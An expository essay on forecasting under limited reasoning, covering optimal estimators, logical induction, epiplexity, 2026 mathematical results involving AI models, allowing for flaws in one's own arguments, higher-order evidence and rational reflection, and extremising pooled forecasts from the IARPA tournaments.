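The example needs a one-way function because the person who chose x can work out the answer immediately. If we drop the requirement that anyone can get the answer quickly, a diagonal argument gives the same gap with no unproven assumption. We list all forecasting programs and, for each n, let each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits label one question. We run the first n programs on these questions, allowing 2ⁿ steps per question and treating any unfinished run as a forecast of 1/2. We then go through the answer keys in a fixed order and adopt the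 first on which none of these programs beats 0.25 by more than 2^(−n/4). For large n such a key exists, because a random key would almost certainly qualify. Every polynomial-time program eventually appears in the list and finishes in time, so none does appreciably better than always saying 1/2. A reasoner with unlimited time can reconstruct the key and get every answer right.

Limited reasoning alone can therefore create the largest average gap that a calibrated forecaster can have. The averaging results for missing information also hold approximately for limited reasoning. They require the forecast to be the average of the better-placed reasoner's credences, and it wasn't obvious that a limited reasoner could meet that condition. Kosoy shows that the error of an optimal estimator is almost uncorrelated with anything an efficient program can compute from the question and the forecast. The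 cross term in the variance identity therefore nearly vanishes, and the variance of the forecasts is lower than the variance of the truth by about the average squared gap.

Under some technical conditions, an optimal estimator is calibrated. Among the questions to which it assigns a probability between 4% and 6%, about 4% to 6% have the answer yes, with a larger margin of error if it seldom gives such forecasts. A limited forecaster who meets this standard therefore can't regularly assign 5% to statements that a perfect reasoner knows to be true.

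### A market in mathematical claims

Kosoy's theory covers classes of questions and excludes single statements such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", partly because a bet on one might never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues handle such statements by treating credences as prices.

Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents represents a credence of 50%. A slow but reliable process publishes theorems day by day. Traders are programs that run in polynomial time and can buy or sell at the posted prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems published so far.

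Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day loses at most 50 cents for each day before the proof appears, then makes 50 cents a day forever. Prices that no efficient trader can exploit form a *logical inductor*, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces them.

If a program can quickly write out a series of true statements, each with a very long proof, the prices of new statements must approach $1 well before their proofs are found. Otherwise a trader could keep buying them cheaply and profit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

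When a sequence of statements has no usable pattern, the price approaches the fraction of statements that are true. Suppose the nth statement is that a certain digit of π is a 7, with positions that increase so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. Suppose also that a tenth of the statements are true, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless subset with a different proportion of true statements. Then the price must approach 10 cents, because traders could profit by selling at anything higher or buying at anything lower. The ideal credence is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, so the gap is about 10 percentage points for nine-tenths of the statements and about 90 for the rest.

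Good credences of this kind can produce a very poor track record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether a digit of π too remote to compute is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digit should say 50% each time. After a block of a billion true statements, most of her 50% forecasts will have been about truths, and the next block may be ten billion falsehoods. Her credences can still be good if they look calibrated only occasionally.

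The main weakness of logical induction is that its guarantees hold only in the limit. There is no useful bound on how long prices take to become sensible, and a logical inductor's prices can be absurd for any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm gives no way to check whether 90% is a reasonable credence in a particular conjecture today.

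### How random the world looks to a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure what a limited observer can and can't predict, in bits. For data X, they consider every program P that can state and sample from a probability distribution within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The first term is the length of the program. At the minimum, it equals the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second term is the average logarithmic penalty for the program's forecasts. At the minimum, it equals the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that still looks random to the observer.

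A pseudorandom generator shows how far time-bounded entropy can exceed ordinary entropy. It stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. A reasoner with unlimited time is uncertain only about the seed, so the ordinary entropy is k. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer the time-bounded entropy is nearly n, while the epiplexity is close to a small constant. With a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output, the time-bounded entropy would be almost a million bits, compared with an ordinary entropy of 256. The limited observer assigns a probability of 50% to every bit, while the unlimited one can use the bits it has seen to rule out seeds until, typically, only one is left, and then predict the rest perfectly.

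Chaotic systems are a less extreme case, and probably a more common one. A limited observer can't predict the state of such a system far ahead, but can learn how often it visits each state and use those frequencies as forecasts. Someone who uses climate records to forecast the weather for a day next year is in a similar position, but closing her gap would take far better measurements as well as more computation.

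For real data, Finzi and colleagues estimate the amounts of structure and apparent randomness by training neural networks, and typically find far more apparent randomness. These estimates can't show that no efficient program could predict the random-looking part, because any pattern the network failed to find also counts as randomness.

### From constructed questions to worldly ones

The closest real match for Kosoy's example is an encrypted message. An eavesdropper who intercepts enough of it usually has all the information needed to recover the text, but can do little with it. Even here, the gap depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. If they do, then P ≠ NP, which means that a computer can't quickly solve some problems whose solutions it can quickly check. A coherent person therefore can't be more confident that one-way functions exist than that P ≠ NP. Whether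 P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains.

Experts have given very different probabilities that P ≠ NP. In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published estimated likelihoods for the main open problems in his field, and *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) reports that he gave P ≠ NP only 80%. He cautioned that the order of his numbers mattered more than their values. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, replied in *NP is Hard* (2018) that the 20% left for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, is closer to Fortnow. He warns against too much scepticism about unproved conjectures and tends to agree with Scott Aaronson that other sciences would by now have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. These people have much the same evidence,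 but we can't use any of the formal standards to determine which of them has the best achievable forecast, because the theories give no useful guarantee about a single question at a given time.

No theorem shows that any particular question about politics or technology resembles a hard-core predicate. The constructed questions were designed to contain no usable pattern, whereas wars and elections have causes, precedents and participants with known habits. To establish that 50% is the best feasible forecast, someone would have to prove that no efficient method does better, and Kosoy points out that the need for such proofs makes optimal estimators hard to construct even in mathematics. A long run of unsuccessful forecasters supports the claim only weakly, since a single better one would refute it.

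In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, Barak discusses the probability that a given point in a network belongs to its largest clique, a clique being a set of points that are all joined to one another. We can see the whole network of n points and know that its largest clique is unique and has n^0.49 members. With 10,000 points, the clique has about 91 members, so the base rate for any point, say point 17, is 0.9%. The ideal credence is 0 or 1, because the network determines the answer. A search algorithm that is still running has partial information about that answer. Barak suggests that in some cases we might hope to find a best algorithm, whose intermediate state would represent what every limited observer can know. Point 17 would then have a best achievable probability, but this is only a hope, and the problem is far tidier than most that forecasters face.

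### Mathematical beliefs tested in 2026

Open problems in mathematics are the most familiar examples of logical uncertainty, and several famous ones were settled in the autumn of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that a certain function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Garrabrant and colleagues had used it as an example of a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence" behind it.

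In October a model built by the AI company OpenAI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The region previously known to be free of zeros narrowed with height, but the new proof established a zero-free strip of fixed width (mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis.

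The ideal credence in the hypothesis was always 1. Good's dynamic probability describes how everyone else's credence changed, and the October result is an example. The full hypothesis implies the weaker one, so someone who learns that the weaker one is true should divide their credence in the full hypothesis by their earlier credence in the weaker one. If those credences were, to invent figures, 90% in the full hypothesis and 95% in the weaker one, the new credence in the full hypothesis would be 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. The proof astonished mathematicians, but it was only modest evidence for the full hypothesis to anyone who already expected both statements to be true.

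Two other widely held beliefs turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network requires an exponent of 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM improvement saves less than 2% of the work for a billion numbers. But the hypotheses were about the exponent, so the ideal credence in them had always been 0.

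The evidence for both hypotheses had looked good. Decades of work had produced faster methods but none that lowered either exponent, and researchers had proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could not do so. They had also shown that a fast method for one particular problem about triangles in networks would give fast methods for both 3SUM and shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many people came to regard this triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Because the problems were connected, a single new algorithm for the triangle problem refuted both hypotheses and several others. The many problems that had resisted improvement therefore provided less independent evidence than their number suggested.

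Researchers also already had nearly everything they needed. The new algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same kind of approach with other identities and failed. Then, in November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for 3SUM on whole numbers, which avoids matrix multiplication and takes about five pages. Researchers had had decades to find this algorithm but lacked the idea.

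Some researchers had tried to guard against this kind of error. Abboud, Williams and Yu (2018) acknowledged in *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture* that the evidence for the field's three main hypotheses was only circumstantial. The third is the strong exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how much faster an algorithm can be than trying every possible solution to a logical puzzle. Their safer conjecture was that at least one of the three is true. *SAT Problems*, a student project at MIT, explains that any one of them might fail, but it seemed far less likely that researchers in three separate fields had all missed a faster algorithm.

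Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the ordinary exponential time hypothesis. Both companies published proofs, and NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that these include versions in Lean, a system in which a computer can check every step. The strong version of the hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so disproving the ordinary version refutes both. Someone who gave each of the three hypotheses a 70% chance of being true and treated them as independent would have put the probability that all three were false at 2.7%. The weak point was the assumption of independence, because people in different fields may share the same blind spots. The reported disproof doesn't rule out one-way functions, which only have to resist polynomial-time attacks, and NDTV notes that it doesn't directly break existing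 encryption. But the existence of one-way functions is also a hardness assumption supported largely by failed attempts to refute it, and the October results are a reason to trust such support somewhat less.

Few people had put numbers on any of this. *Predicting when pnp is resolved* notes that data on the odds for open problems other than P versus NP is scant, and that opinions about the Riemann and 3SUM hypotheses were mostly expressed in words. Williams comes closest to a forecaster with a record. In his talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he took the minority view that the hypothesis was false. He told AFP, in *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he had never fully believed the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis either and now felt vindicated. Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed it with Russell Impagliazzo, said his first reaction was surprise. All three were helping to organise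 an independent review of the proofs.

A forecaster could start by estimating the probability that a widely believed conjecture is true from the share of earlier ones that turned out to be true. Fortnow wrote in 2018 that the vast majority of theorems had gone the way people expected. He added that the major surprises in his field had all come by the early 1990s, so dwelling on them was cherry-picking. The autumn of 2026 added several surprises, but counting only those would also be cherry-picking. The Riemann hypothesis went as expected, and a fair count would also include the many conjectures whose proofs surprised nobody and made no headlines.

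## How should forecasters allow for errors in their own reasoning?

Researchers had good arguments for the 3SUM hypothesis, but it was false. Anyone who reaches a confident conclusion by reasoning runs the same risk. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that, if sound, makes an event X 98% likely. She checks it and finds no mistakes, but she knows that similar arguments have failed before. Her credence in X shouldn't be 98%, because that figure applies only if the argument is sound.

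Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability into two cases:

P(X) = P(X | sound)P(sound) + P(X | flawed)P(flawed).

If such arguments hold up 80% of the time, and she would give X a 30% chance if this one failed, then

P(X) = 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.844.

The 30% is her *fallback probability*, the credence she would have if she set the main argument aside. The answer depends heavily on this number, which might come from a base rate, a cruder argument or other people's opinions.

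| Fallback probability | Credence in X |
|---|---|
| 5% | 79.4% |
| 30% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 88.4% |
| 90% | 96.4% |
| 99.5% | 98.3% |

Doubt about the argument pulls her forecast towards the fallback, which need not be 50%. If the fallback is 90%, no amount of doubt about the argument can take her forecast below 90%. In the last row, doubting the argument makes her more confident. If the fallback is 5%, enough doubt takes her forecast below 50%. For example, if arguments like hers held up only 10% of the time, she should give X a probability of about 14%.

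The reasoning behind her 30% fallback may also be flawed, and so may the reasoning behind any further fallback, but these later steps hardly affect her answer. Suppose the reasoning behind the 30% also holds up 80% of the time, and she has no idea what she would think if that failed too. The unknown third estimate has a weight of only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so her answer must lie between 83.2% and 87.2%.

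Forecasters can easily make two mistakes with the formula. The first is to count the same doubt twice. If a forecaster lowered her estimate from 99.9% to 98% to allow for errors in her reasoning, she should put 99.9% into the formula. The second is to assume that a flaw in the argument is no evidence about X. If a talented group spends years looking for a proof of a claim and the best one they find is flawed, that is some evidence against the claim, so the fallback probability should be lower than if nobody had tried.

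### Very small probabilities

Ord and his co-authors focused mainly on catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a one in a billion chance of happening. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to our overall probability of the catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report would almost certainly have been flawed.

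A one in a thousand chance of error makes almost no difference to ordinary probabilities. The forecaster with the 98% argument has to adjust her forecast a lot only because her arguments fail so often.

Published science also contains errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. Many such errors leave a paper's conclusion intact, so neither figure is quite the P(flawed) in the formula, but both are far larger than one in a billion.

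Their test case was the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had calculated that the chance of one collider producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through billions of years of natural collisions, but nobody would be here to consider the question if the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis still supported the original conclusion, giving a risk below one in a trillion per year.

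According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a later collider. No one could justify a credence that low with a single argument, because the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰.

One objection is that greater uncertainty could lower the probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any estimate we would use if the argument were flawed is higher. For the same reason, doubt nearly always lowers a probability that is very close to 1. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the estimate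 is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

A forecaster can be more confident when independent arguments support the same conclusion. If she finds a second argument for 98% that is also sound 80% of the time, and the two fail independently, both are flawed only 4% of the time. If she falls back to 30% when both are flawed, her credence rises from 84.4% to 95.3%. But the three hardness hypotheses that failed in 2026 show that arguments can look independent and still fail together.

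### Who can be right a million times?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument from calibration, in response to readers who wanted to put the chance of dangerous superintelligent AI within a century at one in a million or less. A calibrated person who says "one in a million" is wrong once in a million such statements. Alexander calculates that a million predictions, at 25 to the page, would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. So someone who gives human-level AI a one in a million chance this century should expect to be able to fill those books with equally contentious predictions about technology and be wrong once.

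Few people have been shown to be anywhere near that reliable. In the experiments Alexander describes, people who said they were 99% sure of their answers to true-or-false questions were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who claimed million-to-one certainty were wrong about 5% of the time. In a survey he mentions of about 1,400 readers of a rationalist forum, about 80 were at least 99.9% sure that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that there are none, so at least 80 of them were wrong.

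Even a perfect record is weak support for claims of extreme reliability. A forecaster who is wrong 0.3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 1,000 forecasts in a row right, so a thousand successes don't come close to establishing million-to-one reliability.

The obvious objection is that many propositions deserve tiny probabilities. A person with one lottery ticket out of a hundred million can be extremely sure of losing. Alexander accepts this, and says that the million statements are easy to write in this case, because one can go through the ticket holders and predict that each will lose. A good model of the draw justifies the confidence, but a bad model can produce equally small numbers. He imagines someone arguing in 2015 that Hillary Clinton had a one in 150 million chance of becoming president because about 150 million Americans were eligible.

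The sound/flawed formula helps explain why doubt about the model matters more in the Clinton example than in the lottery. If the lottery is rigged, the model of a fair draw is wrong, but a ticket holder with no connection to the riggers still has almost no chance of winning, so doubt about the model barely changes the forecast. If the model that gives 150 million candidates equal chances is wrong, we fall back on polls and party politics, which gave Clinton a substantial chance. For a claim about future technology, the effect of doubting the main argument depends on whether anything else makes the claim improbable.

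Ignorance can justify a confident forecast. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a forum post, discusses engineers who need to know whether two satellites will collide. Suppose a pass within 10 metres counts as a collision, and the engineers' best estimate is that the satellites are heading straight for each other. In a simple one-dimensional version of the problem, a typical measurement error of 10 metres gives a 68% chance of collision. The chance falls to 8% with an error of 100 metres and 0.8% with an error of a kilometre, so worse data make the engineers more confident that the satellites are safe.

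The post treats this as an error in the reasoning, since noisy instruments don't make anyone safer. Several people replied that someone with such poor data should believe the low number, because any given pair of satellites very rarely collides. They seem right about the probability to assign, but an engineer who gets 0.8% from poor data has much more reason to measure again than one who gets 0.8% from good data, because a better measurement could raise the estimate to 68% or higher.

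### Evidence about one's own reliability

So far the forecaster has had a general record of how often her arguments fail, but sometimes she gets a specific warning. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, describes a pilot who works out, with extreme confidence, that there is enough fuel to reach a more distant airstrip. The pilot then notices that the altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At that height, lack of oxygen can impair people's judgment while they feel perfectly well. The altimeter reading is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone has handled their other evidence, and it bears on the fuel only indirectly.

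Christensen thinks it would be grossly irrational for the pilot to stay as confident as before, even if the altimeter is broken and the original reasoning was faultless. Flying on would be reckless, he argues, because the confidence is no longer justified. If the pilot were entitled to be nearly certain about the fuel, flying on would be reasonable. The possible errors are also lopsided, because a very high credence could be much too high but can't be much too low.

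Some philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, resist the demand to lower one's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents the argument for the opposing view, which is that the fuel figures strongly support the conclusion, and whether the pilot has enough oxygen has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. Dorst, in *Evidence*, uses the term "splitters" for people who allow a person's beliefs about a subject to conflict with their beliefs about what they ought to think about it, and he includes Lasonen-Aarnio and Timothy Williamson. On the splitters' view, the pilot could reasonably be sure about the fuel while thinking that this confidence is probably unjustified.

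That combination sounds odd. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz write that taking both kinds of evidence at face value seems to leave people with incoherent beliefs. A splitter can reply that the oddness comes from the misleading warning, which shouldn't force someone who has reasoned correctly to abandon a correct conclusion.

Part of this dispute is less pressing here because the achievable forecast is defined as the one produced by the method that does best over a class of cases. Pilots who ignore altitude warnings will do better on the flights where their reasoning was fine and worse on the flights where it wasn't. If thin air makes enough of them badly overconfident, the better method is for pilots to become less confident after every warning, including the misleading ones. This doesn't settle what the evidence supports on a particular flight. A reasoner who was immune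 to hypoxia and knew it would ignore the altimeter, so a pilot who reasoned correctly and then heeds the warning moves further from the ideal credence.

Christensen goes further and questions whether even a perfect reasoner could be certain of being perfect. He suggests that ideal thinkers should be slightly less than certain of logical truths, although this violates the probability axioms. On his view, an ideal thinker who had factored 7614829 should still have a credence slightly above 0 that the number is prime.

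*Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes calibrationism, a simple rule for using higher-order evidence, as the view that people should align their credences with their reliability. Suppose two equally good reasoners split a restaurant bill and get different answers, and each thinks it equally likely that the other is right. Under this rule, both should be 50% confident in their own answers. The sound/flawed formula gives about the same result, because a person who makes a mistake in a sum almost never gets the right total by luck, so the fallback is close to 0. Flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by luck on a yes-or-no question. Someone whose reasoning is sound 80% of the time, with a fallback of 50%, should be 90% confident of a conclusion that sound reasoning would make certain.

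### Matching the rational credence

A forecaster may also have an opinion about what the ideal credence is. The philosophers in this dispute usually speak of the "rational" credence, meaning the one that best fits all of a person's evidence. Christensen considers a principle he calls *Rational Reflection*:

Cr(A | the rational credence in A is n) = n,

where Cr is the person's own credence. It follows that her credence should equal her expectation of the rational credence. For example, someone with a credence of 70% that a Democrat will win the next election can think it equally likely that the rational credence is 60% or 80%. But if she learns that she nearly always exaggerates the chance of unwelcome results, and a Democratic victory would be unwelcome to her, she should come down from 70%.

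Christensen illustrates the appeal of the principle with an oracle. A bettor studies a lot of racing data and gives a horse a 40% chance of finishing in the money. An entirely trustworthy oracle then says that the data support 70%. The bettor should clearly move to about 70%. If the oracle says only that the right figure is between 60% and 80%, the bettor should move into that range.

Williamson devised the example that raises the problem, and *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga 2013) gives a version with numbers. You glance at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. It reads 12:17, but your eyesight isn't sharp enough to tell that from 12:16 or 12:18. You should be about 33% confident in each of the three times. Let H be the claim that the clock reads one of these three times. Your credence in H is then 99%.

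Now ask what credence in H is rational. If the clock reads 12:17, it is 99%. If it reads 12:16, your credence should be spread over 12:15, 12:16 and 12:17, and only about 66% of it falls within H. The same applies to 12:18. Your expectation of the rational credence is therefore about

0.33 × 0.99 + 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.76.

Rational Reflection requires your credence in H to be 76%, but 99% seems exactly right for someone with your eyesight.

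Williamson (2014) uses the clock to argue that a person can know something even though their own evidence makes it very unlikely that they know it. He calls this *improbable knowing*. Suppose you can know the hand's position only to within one minute. When it reads 12:17 you know H, but at 12:16 or 12:18 you would not. Your evidence makes the three times equally likely, so the probability on that evidence that you know H is only about a third. With a finer scale and a margin of ten positions on each side, the same reasoning gives one in 21. If Williamson is right, a person can also be entitled to high confidence while having good reason to doubt that they are.

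Elga shows that the conflict doesn't depend on clocks. Suppose you think that a set of credences, P′, might be the rational one. The more general form of Rational Reflection requires you to adopt all of P′ on learning that it is rational. Given that P′ is rational, you must be certain that it is, so P′ must also give the claim "P′ is rational" a probability of 1. The principle therefore allows you to be unsure what is rational only if you are certain that you ought to be sure. That requirement is too strong for someone with reason to doubt her own thinking, such as a pilot who has just had a warning about oxygen.

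*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* argues that such criticisms fail. It claims that ideal agents make random errors but not systematic ones, and that Christensen and Elga both neglect this distinction.

Elga's own solution is to revise the principle. If you learn that P′ is rational, you have learned something that P′ may not have taken into account. You should therefore adopt the credence that P′ would give after learning the same thing:

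P(H | P′ is rational) = P′(H | P′ is rational).

In the clock case, learning which credences are rational tells you what time the clock reads. If that time is one of the three in H, you become certain of H, so the revised principle gives 99%, as it should.

Even after the revision, some forecasters should still match the average of the credences that might be rational. Elga's Pangloss is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, but has no idea whether the rational credence is 99% or 66%. Learning that it is 66% wouldn't tell him how the talks will turn out, whereas learning the rational credence in the clock case reveals the time. If he learned that it is 66%, he should therefore be about 66% confident, and his credence now should be about 82%, roughly the average of the two.

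### Trusting the evidence

Elga's principle avoids the contradiction, but it is a weak requirement on its own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which exactly one of two possibilities, a and b, is true, and an expert always gives the true one a probability of only 20%. You give each 50%. Your credences satisfy Elga's principle, because if you and the expert both learned what the expert's probabilities were, you would agree about everything. Yet you know in advance that the expert will lose every even-money bet on a or b, so it would be strange to say that you defer to the expert.

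Dorst's alternative is *Trust*. In its simplest form, writing P for the rational credence whatever it is, it says

P(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If you learn that your evidence makes q at least 90% likely, you should be at least 90% confident of q. A matching rule for "at most" follows. The rules use thresholds because learning that the figure is at least 90% can't count against q, whereas learning an exact figure can, by ruling out a higher one that you had thought possible.

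Dorst and colleagues strengthen this into a principle called Total Trust, which applies to estimates of any quantity. They prove that it holds exactly when you would be content to let the expert make any decision for you. Your credence can then differ somewhat from your expectation of the expert's credence. Suppose you are 50% confident in a, and the expert's credence in a is 90% when a is true and 20% when b is true. Your expectation of the expert's credence in a is 55%. You can still trust the expert completely, because the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases.

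### When the ideal credence could be at either extreme

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the ideal credence in some event is either 95% or 5%, but doesn't know which. If w is her probability that it is 95%, then according to Rational Reflection, she should forecast 0.95w + 0.05(1 − w). If w is 30%, her forecast should be 32%, the same as the mechanic's forecast for an unlabelled pump.

Under Trust, if she learned that the ideal credence was 95%, she would have to be at least 95% confident, so this case contributes between 0.285 and 0.3 to her forecast. If she learned that it was 5%, she could be at most 5% confident, so this case contributes between 0 and 0.035. Her forecast must therefore lie between 28.5% and 33.5%.

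| View | 30% likely that the ideal is 95% | 50% likely that the ideal is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Reflection | 32% | 50% |
| Elga's revised principle, if learning the ideal credence reveals nothing further about the event | 32% | 50% |
| Elga's revised principle alone | No limit | No limit |
| Trust | 28.5% to 33.5% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| Splitting | 95% or 5%, whichever the evidence supports | 95% or 5%, whichever the evidence supports |

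The splitters' answer is the only one that calls for great confidence, but it is of little use to her because she can't work out which extreme the evidence supports. If she guesses, she is like the mechanic who says 95% or 5% after only shaking the pump.

Under the other views, she can't treat 50% as a default. Under Rational Reflection, she gets 50% only if she thinks the two extremes equally likely, and under Trust she can stray only slightly from that. If she has reason to think the low extreme more likely, her forecast has to fall. When she gives the low extreme a 90% chance, Rational Reflection gives 14%. If she forecasts 5% while thinking there is a good chance that the ideal credence is 95%, she also breaks the q/r limit. Merely suspecting that the ideal credence is extreme doesn't make her forecast more confident in any of these calculations, because she needs a reason to favour one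 direction to move away from 50%.

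## How much do information, time and effort sharpen real forecasts?

We could calculate the mechanic's gap because the example supplied the true chances. Nobody supplies them for elections, interest rates or product launches. But when two forecasters answer the same questions, their scores put a minimum on the gap of the worse one. The expected Brier score of a forecast f splits around the chance p just as it did around a forecaster's own credence, so over many questions, apart from luck in how events turn out,

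mean Brier score = average of (f − p)² + average of p(1 − p).

The last term is the same for everyone, so if one forecaster scores 0.14 and another scores 0.08, the first must have an average squared gap of at least 0.06. Her typical gap (the square root of that average) is at least 24 percentage points. The argument requires that neither forecaster knows anything about the outcome that isn't already reflected in the chance. It also works for ideal credence, if the ideal reasoner has all the evidence either forecaster has.

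Those two scores come from contests in forecasting world events that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. A team called the Good Judgment Project entered thousands of volunteers, and each year it put its most accurate 2%, whom it called *superforecasters*, into elite teams. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts that stood 30 days before each question was settled. On the same 140 questions, members of ordinary teams with some training in probability scored 0.14 and superforecasters scored 0.08. The ordinary team members were therefore typically at least 24 percentage points from the true probability, though we can't tell from the scores whether they were too timid or too bold.

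### Why an average of good forecasts is too timid

Combining several ordinary forecasts can also produce a better one, and here the direction of the error is predictable. Suppose half the pumps in a new batch will fail. One mechanic listens to each pump and another measures its pressure. Each test is right for 70% of pumps, and their errors are independent. Each mechanic puts a pump's chance of failure at either 70% or 30%, and both are calibrated.

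When both mechanics say 70%, their average is 70%, but the probability of failure given both tests is about 84%. Both tests indicate failure for 49% of the pumps that will fail and only 9% of those that won't, which gives 49/(49 + 9). Each mechanic is right to stop at 70%, because she doesn't know what the other found. Averaging their forecasts improves the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.193. Forecasting 84% when both say 70%, and 16% when both say 30%, improves it to 0.181.

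The same thing happens with any two calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree. Write m for the average of their forecasts q₁ and q₂, and Y for the outcome. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so

Cov(m, Y) = ½Var(q₁) + ½Var(q₂),

Var(m) = ½Var(q₁) + ½Var(q₂) − ¼Var(q₁ − q₂).

The first quantity is larger, so when m rises by one point, the frequency of the event tends to rise by more than one point. For the two mechanics, the ratio is 0.0400/0.0232, or about 1.72, so an average 20 points above the base rate should be raised to about 34 points above it.

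*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows that the right correction depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both mechanics had read the same pressure gauge, 70% would be correct, and moving to 84% would score worse than either mechanic's own forecast.

### Extremising in practice

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, tested a correction on the first year of the tournament, in which 1,973 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They replaced the pooled forecast p with

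t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

When a is above 1, this *extremises* the forecast, pushing it towards 0 or 1. With a = 2, it turns the mechanics' 70% into 84%. For 80 questions with two possible answers, Baron and colleagues split the forecasters on each question into two halves by self-rated expertise. They then found the value of a that gave each half the best Brier score.

| Pooled forecast | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
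|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The gains are large. The less expert half of the forecasters improved by 29%, and their extremised mean (the average forecast pushed away from 50%) beat that of the experts. Extremising with a = 3.08 raises a pooled forecast of 70% to 93%.

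Missing information is one of the two reasons in the paper's title, and random error near the ends of the scale is the other. If a group's belief is 99%, errors can pull individual answers down a long way but can't push them up by more than one percentage point, so the mean ends up too close to 50%. This doesn't affect the median, but the medians still needed extremising, which suggests that people also kept their forecasts closer to 50% because they knew they lacked information.

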